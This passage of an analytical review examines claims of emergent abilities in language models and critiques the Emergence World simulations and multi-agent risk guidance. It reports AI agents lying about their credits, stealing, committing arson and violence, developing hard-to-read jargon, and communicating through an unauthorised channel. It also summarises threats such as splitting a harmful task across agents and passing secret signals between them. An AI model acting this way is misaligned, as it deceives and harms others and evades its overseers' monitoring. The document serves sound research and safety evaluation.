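Wei and colleagues describe a null result that did not hold for a larger model. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Chinchilla, a later model, also failed. Then PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and the same general kind of architecture, scored above chance after training with about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. The earlier models did fail the test, but probably not for the reason GPT-3's developers suggested.

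An ability can appear without an increase in model size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model, which are both larger and scored near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or differences in architecture may explain this.

More recent results make it even harder to extend a null result beyond the models tested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* summarises work by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed a small set of synthetic biographies into a large collection of web text. A model learned almost nothing from the biographies when their share of the mixture was below a critical threshold, even after training on each fact thousands of times, but began to learn them above it. A null result just below the threshold would therefore poorly predict what the same model could learn from a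 slightly different mixture. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that a null result can be a poor predictor even of another run at the same model size.

Training methods have changed as well. Training on a stronger model's answers can help a model with problems that it had almost never solved, as the positive control in Xu and colleagues' 2026 experiment showed. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 are also trained with reinforcement learning, and they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. By 2025, o3 had scored 87.7 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions, better than human experts according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

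This doesn't overturn Lu and colleagues' findings about the models they tested, because o3 has had the kind of extra training that their strictest conditions were meant to exclude. A high score on science questions may also partly reflect memorization. But the University of Bath's prediction that language models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grew now looks wrong. The experiments measured what some models did without help, which gave little basis for predicting what models with different training would do.

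### Emergence without a jump

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides of the dispute are using the wrong kind of evidence. Their standard for emergence is a simpler description of what happens inside the network, which can exist without any abrupt change. Schaeffer and colleagues' smooth curves therefore can't rule out emergence, and Wei and colleagues' jumps can't establish it. For example, a program may fail completely until a developer adds the last missing line. Its performance then jumps, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call the result emergent.

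They distinguish two routes to complex behaviour. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple components following simple rules produce a complex structure, as when molecules form a crystal. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes its structure from a complex environment, as brains and economies do. Language models belong to the second group because they learn from enormous amounts of human text. Claims that an ability emerged in a language model therefore need stronger evidence, since training may in effect have programmed the ability in. A language model's ability to deal with the world is less surprising the more of that world its training language already describes.

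Krakauer and colleagues list five kinds of evidence, and expect at least some of them to be present in a genuine case:

1. Adding components produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
2. The system undergoes a rapid transition to such an organisation.
3. The system compresses information and uses the compressed form.
4. It discovers a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities.
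5. What it learns on one task helps it with different ones.

They regard Othello-GPT as a possible example of compression, but think there is only weak evidence that the network uses its board representation. This seems too harsh given the experiments that edited the representation. They also doubt that the representation is very compressed, since it may be a large collection of local rules, and that doubt is harder to answer.

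They also distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator is good at arithmetic, but it can't adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. They define intelligence as solving many problems with a few compact ideas, and they think language models have at best shown emergent capability. This conclusion depends partly on their definition. A model that solved new problems inefficiently, with an untidy collection of methods, would not count as intelligent, although its abilities could matter just as much to the people they affect.

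*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* turns the internal standard into three tests: whether a simple circuit inside the network tracks the ability, whether changing that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit can be used to predict the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. Researchers have begun to gather this evidence for a few abilities, but most of the 137 on Wei and colleagues' list remain untested.

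## Simulated towns and risk guidance: emergence taken as given

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days each, in which language model agents talked, traded, voted and attacked each other. Almost anything the agents did could have resulted from their interaction. The researchers built the platform on the premise that coalitions, drift and collapse appear when agents interact for long enough, so they set out to observe such behaviour rather than to test whether interaction causes it.

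### Five towns

Each town had ten agents and more than 40 locations, such as a library and a police station. A single model ran all ten agents in each of the first four towns, and the fifth town mixed those four models. Every agent had a role, lasting memories and access to more than 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places. Agents lost energy constantly and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned mainly by persuading others to vote for their achievements. Any agent could propose a law, which needed 70 percent approval to pass. Agents could also vote to delete an agent.

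The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents had tools for punching, stealing and burning down buildings. The table counts successful uses of those tools as crimes.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
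| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 15 |

The Grok total comes from Fortune (2026), and the Gemini and GPT-5-mini totals come from Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc, incendiază orașe*. The mixed total includes at least one act of intimidation, which the official crime count leaves out. The Grok agents all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but failed to keep themselves alive.

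The Claude town was peaceful but not honest. Akkil and colleagues compared what agents said with the record of their credits, and confirmed 18 false claims of poverty there, more than in any other town. A typical agent announced that it had no credits and would soon shut down, while it still had some. (A lie told to five agents counts five times, so there were far fewer separate episodes.)

The Claude agents also cast 98 percent of their votes in favour of proposals. The voting rule may partly explain this apparently extreme conformity, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author supported it. If voting closed at that point, agents who opposed the proposal often never got to vote.

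### Behaviour that was already in the prompt

A simpler explanation for some of the agents' behaviour is that they followed their role descriptions. On the first day in the Claude town, an agent called Flora proposed a tax on inactive agents. Flora's role description called for taxes, penalties and an economy that punishes inaction. In the mixed town, an agent called Lovely built a brick monument to dead agents, which Akkil and colleagues present as an example of constructive emergence. Lovely's role was to preserve the town's shared history and create rituals.

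Violence in the Grok town began when Blackbox punched Anchor, who hit back. Blackbox's description included "take what you can", and Anchor's job was to manufacture conflict by means that included "physical confrontations". The arson tool's description reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". These prompts would be hard to reconcile with the PIMMUR principle of minimal control.

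Akkil and colleagues gave all five towns the same roles, rules, tools and starting resources, so none of these can explain why the towns differed. The contrast between the Claude and Grok towns is reasonable evidence that the model matters, if it holds across runs. But it isn't evidence of emergence, because ten agents that are each more prone to violence will produce a more violent town even if their interaction adds nothing.

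### One agent and a burned house

The evidence for an effect of interaction comes mainly from the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues report that agents behaved differently there than among copies of themselves, and call this "normative drift". They conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports that Claude-based agents committed intimidation and theft in the mixed town after following the rules in their own town.

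In fact, only one Claude agent, Kade, did so. On day 10, after Flora (run by Gemini in this town) had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and used the theft tool on Flora twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed town, committed none.

In the Claude town, Kade took 1,826 actions without a violation. If Kade averaged one such episode every 4,122 actions regardless of its neighbours, there would be a 64 percent chance of seeing none in 1,826. The other nine Claude agents also committed no crimes in that town, which makes the contrast more informative. If they were about as active as Kade, and the mixed town's rate of one episode per 8,168 Claude actions applied, the chance of seeing none in the whole Claude town would be about 11 percent, which is weak evidence of a difference.

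Grok agents seem to show a much larger effect in the opposite direction. They broke rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in the Grok town, but in only 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. However, the first figure covers all ten roles and the second covers only three. Grok played Anchor, the agent told to manufacture conflict, in the Grok town but not in the mixed one. The published logs should allow a fairer comparison of the same three characters in both towns.

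Crime in the mixed town also levelled off late in the run, which Akkil and colleagues say may reflect saturation or growing restraint. But only three agents survived to the end, so the levelling off could also reflect having fewer agents left to commit crimes. Flora and Mira, both run by Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations, and Antena 3 reports that Mira ended its own life.

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times", without saying how many, and report one representative run of each. They say the general character of each town was consistent across runs, but do not say whether Claude agents committed crimes in the other mixed runs. They caution that their observations are illustrations, not causal claims about the models. Satya Nitta, a co-author and the chief executive of Emergence AI, publicly made a much stronger claim. According to Verdict, he said that "no amount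 of model-level guardrails" could keep such systems from becoming unpredictable. The article also reports that he argued for a safety layer based on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification.

Emergence AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since its web page for *EMERGENCE WORLD* advertises "verified, governed AI agents" for businesses. The counts may still be right, and others can check them using the released prompts and logs, but the commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent replication.

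### Turning the observation into a test

The study never tests a Claude agent alone or with controlled neighbours. Four additions would make it possible to say what caused Kade's crimes.

| Addition | Explanation it could exclude |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of both towns | The towns differed by chance |
| Scripted or replayed neighbours | The crimes required neighbours that respond to Kade |
| Matched event histories | Arson alone provoked the crimes, whatever the town's norms |
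| One agent given the same prompts | The crimes required a live town |

A large effect would take few runs to detect. Suppose a Claude agent committed a crime in every mixed run and in no Claude-only run. With three runs of each, a two-sided exact test gives a p-value of 0.10, and with four it gives 0.03. Akkil and colleagues may already have enough runs for this test.

In a replay, Kade would see a recording of its neighbours from an earlier run, so its actions couldn't change theirs. If Kade still stole, exposure to the neighbours would be enough to produce the theft, without any back-and-forth. Replays stop making sense once Kade does something different from the earlier run, for example when a neighbour complains about a theft that hasn't happened this time. Scripted neighbours, which follow a fixed program, avoid that problem. They could also show whether the arsonist has to be a language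 model.

The most obvious baseline explanation is that Kade had the same tendency to retaliate in both towns, but someone burned its home in only one of them. Researchers could test this by matching the event histories. They would place a scripted arsonist in an otherwise peaceful Claude town and have it burn Kade's home and the library as often as in the mixed town. If Kade retaliated equally often there, the arson would explain the crimes, and researchers would not need to suppose that Kade had absorbed its neighbours' norms. If Kade retaliated only in the mixed town, drift would become much more plausible.

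The single-agent test is probably the easiest to run. Researchers could take the full prompt that Kade received just before the first theft, including Kade's memories, and send it to Claude a thousand times outside the town. They could then remove the arson from the memories, or the instruction to take risks from the role description, and see which change made theft less common. If Claude stole equally often without the arson in its memories, researchers wouldn't need provocation or norms to explain the theft. The test removes the live neighbours but keeps the social situation, because the prompt still has to describe somebody to steal from.

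Even if all of Kade's behaviour came from a fixed tendency to retaliate, the crimes would still have depended on what Flora did. As with the language models in the naming game, whether this counts as emergence depends on which observations of the individual agents we pool. Each agent's behaviour among its own copies doesn't account for the crimes, but a full record of how each agent responds to provocation might.

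### A second set of towns and a different design

Emergence AI released Emergence World 2 in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a 16-day trial in which researchers exposed the agents to phishing attacks and misinformation. Barkley counts seven worlds, while La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* lists seven with one model each and an eighth that mixed them. The Grok world again died out on the fourth day, although it ran a newer Grok model. This suggests that the first collapse wasn't a fluke, but it doesn't show whether interaction, the model or the survival rules caused the collapses.

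The new study's most widely reported finding was that agents developed jargon that people struggled to understand. According to Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026), the study has not been peer reviewed, and Nitta said there was clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent. The study's own report makes a weaker claim. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты»*, the researchers say shared jargon alone doesn't show an intent to conceal, and other language models, not people, judged which messages were unintelligible. A useful baseline would be a lone agent that writes notes to itself for 16 days, since its language might drift too.

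In another project from 2026, the developer tries to avoid provoking the behaviour under study. He or she put four models from different companies in a shared world without destructive tools. The design calls for 30-day cycles separated by two-day windows. The developer can change the software only during those windows, except for urgent fixes, which the system logs. A language model tags each proposed finding as agent behaviour, an artefact of the scaffolding (the software around the models) or ambiguous. If artefacts make up more than 30 percent of the tags, the developer discards all findings about the agents from that cycle.

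The developer set these thresholds in advance, which is an improvement on picking out interesting episodes afterwards. But the first full cycle hadn't started when the developer described the design, so there were no results. Two trial runs had produced only one kind of signal, with an average confidence below the project's threshold. The tags also address a different question from the four additions above. The tag "agent behaviour" can't show that interaction mattered, because an agent that would have done the same thing alone still gets it.

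### Why risk guidance assumes interaction

People who decide whether a system is safe to deploy often assume the opposite. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose additions to a guide from OWASP, which publishes software security advice. They want security researchers to consider what is mathematically or physically possible, not only incidents that have already happened.

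Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe one threat in which an attacker divides a harmful task among several agents, each of which follows its own rules. No agent receives enough of the task to recognise it as harmful. Testing the agents one at a time would miss this, much as testing the inputs to an XOR one at a time finds no effect. They therefore suggest testing the whole system. Testers can delay or corrupt messages to see whether other agents catch the errors, or plant misinformation in one agent and measure how far it spreads.

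*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report for the Australian government, extends the concern to agents that belong to different organisations. It warns that failures can emerge from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. A company that runs every agent can inspect and change the whole system. It can't do this when its agents interact with other organisations' agents on the open internet, and it may not know which ones they will meet. The report lists multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that must be closed for its recommended controls to work.

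There is a strong case for this approach. A safety test of each agent covers only the situations in the test, and other agents create new ones. A test without a burned house would have missed Kade's crimes, for example, even if they had nothing to do with shifting norms. A null result from one group of agents may also be weak evidence about the next group, and developers may retire a model before a long study of it is finished. The harm can also be serious. Exame reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through an unauthorised channel during the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and that about 700 took part. The incident doesn't prove that a single agent couldn't have done the same, but few companies would want to wait for an experiment to find out.

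### The same null result in a paper and in a deployment

In research, the burden of proof usually falls on whoever claims an effect exists. If missing a real interaction does much more harm than a false alarm, it can make sense to put the burden on whoever claims the interaction is absent.

Suppose a company has two agents that are safe on their own, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they can cause a serious failure together. If they can, the failure appears in 5 percent of test runs; otherwise it never appears. The company runs the pair 20 times and sees no failure.

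A real hazard would go unseen in all 20 runs with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The probability that the hazard exists is now

(0.2 × 0.36) / (0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.08

The test had only 64 percent power, and the data are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14 percent. Suppose a researcher wants to be 95 percent sure before claiming that the hazard does or doesn't exist. At 8 percent, she can claim neither, so she should report that the test did not show a harmful interaction.

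A $100,000 safeguard would prevent the failure, which would cost the company $10 million if the hazard exists. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is about 0.082 × $10 million, or $820,000, so the company should buy it even though the interaction probably doesn't exist.

| Decision | Probability needed | Result at 8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in a paper that the interaction exists | 95% | Not shown |
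| Pay for the safeguard | 1% | Assume it |

The 1 percent threshold is the cost of the safeguard divided by the loss it prevents. The company could meet the burden of proof with more testing. After 63 runs without a failure, the probability of a hazard would drop below 1 percent, and the safeguard would no longer be worth its cost.

These numbers depend heavily on the initial guess. If the company had guessed 1 percent instead of 20, the expected loss after 20 clean runs would be about $36,000, and the company should skip the safeguard. So even with the burden of proof reversed, it still needs evidence about how common such hazards are. And nobody should later cite the company's purchase of the safeguard as evidence that the interaction was real.

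### Which interactions should a company guard against?

The example assumes that the company knows what kind of failure to prevent. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt list 17 classes of threat, from gradual changes in a task as agents pass it along to secret signals between agents. If the 8 percent refers to a hazard of unknown kind, and each class needs its own $100,000 safeguard, covering all 17 would cost $1.7 million, about twice the expected loss. Assuming only that agents may interact badly would then no longer justify the spending, and the company would have to find out which interactions are likely.

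Safeguards can also work against each other. Rewriting the messages between agents may disrupt secret signals, but it can remove context that the agents need. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt list this loss of context as a threat. Adding such a safeguard in response to a false alarm can therefore make a system less safe as well as more expensive.

The right safeguard depends on why Kade committed crimes. If it picked up its neighbours' norms, a company might keep models from different vendors apart. Separating them would do little if Kade would respond the same way to any burned house. If the role description was to blame, rewriting it could be enough. Akkil and colleagues also recommend blocking dangerous actions in the software itself. This is a better choice while the cause is unknown, because it would help under all three explanations, at least for harms that depend on a specific tool.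 It wouldn't stop the Claude agents from lying about their credits, because lying requires only speech.

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025) argues that much of this field uses its terms too loosely. Many systems called multi-agent only combine answers, for example by majority vote, and much of the apparent cooperation follows a script. Claims of emergence usually come from letting a simulation run and reporting whatever looks interesting. La Malfa and colleagues see no agreed way to measure or falsify such claims, or to distinguish real coordination from coincidence and from what a capable model could do alone. They call for definitions and benchmarks that could prove a claim wrong.

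Emergence World partly answers this criticism. Akkil and colleagues counted crimes, votes and survivors, and they rejected several of a language model's accusations of lying after checking them against the credit records. Their treatment of constructive behaviour is much closer to what La Malfa and colleagues object to. Akkil and colleagues argue that the natural evidence for such behaviour is the thing an agent produces, such as Lovely's monument, rather than a score. But we can't tell from the monument alone whether Lovely needed a society to produce it or only a role description.

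A security engineer may reasonably care less about the terminology, because a scripted chain of agents can leak private data whether or not it counts as a multi-agent system. In their textbook chapter, van Duijn and colleagues ask students both to question claims of emergence and to assess the safety risks of open-ended groups of agents. The terms start to matter to the engineer when she looks for evidence about her own system, because a study of agents that vote separately provides very little evidence about agents that can burn down each other's houses.
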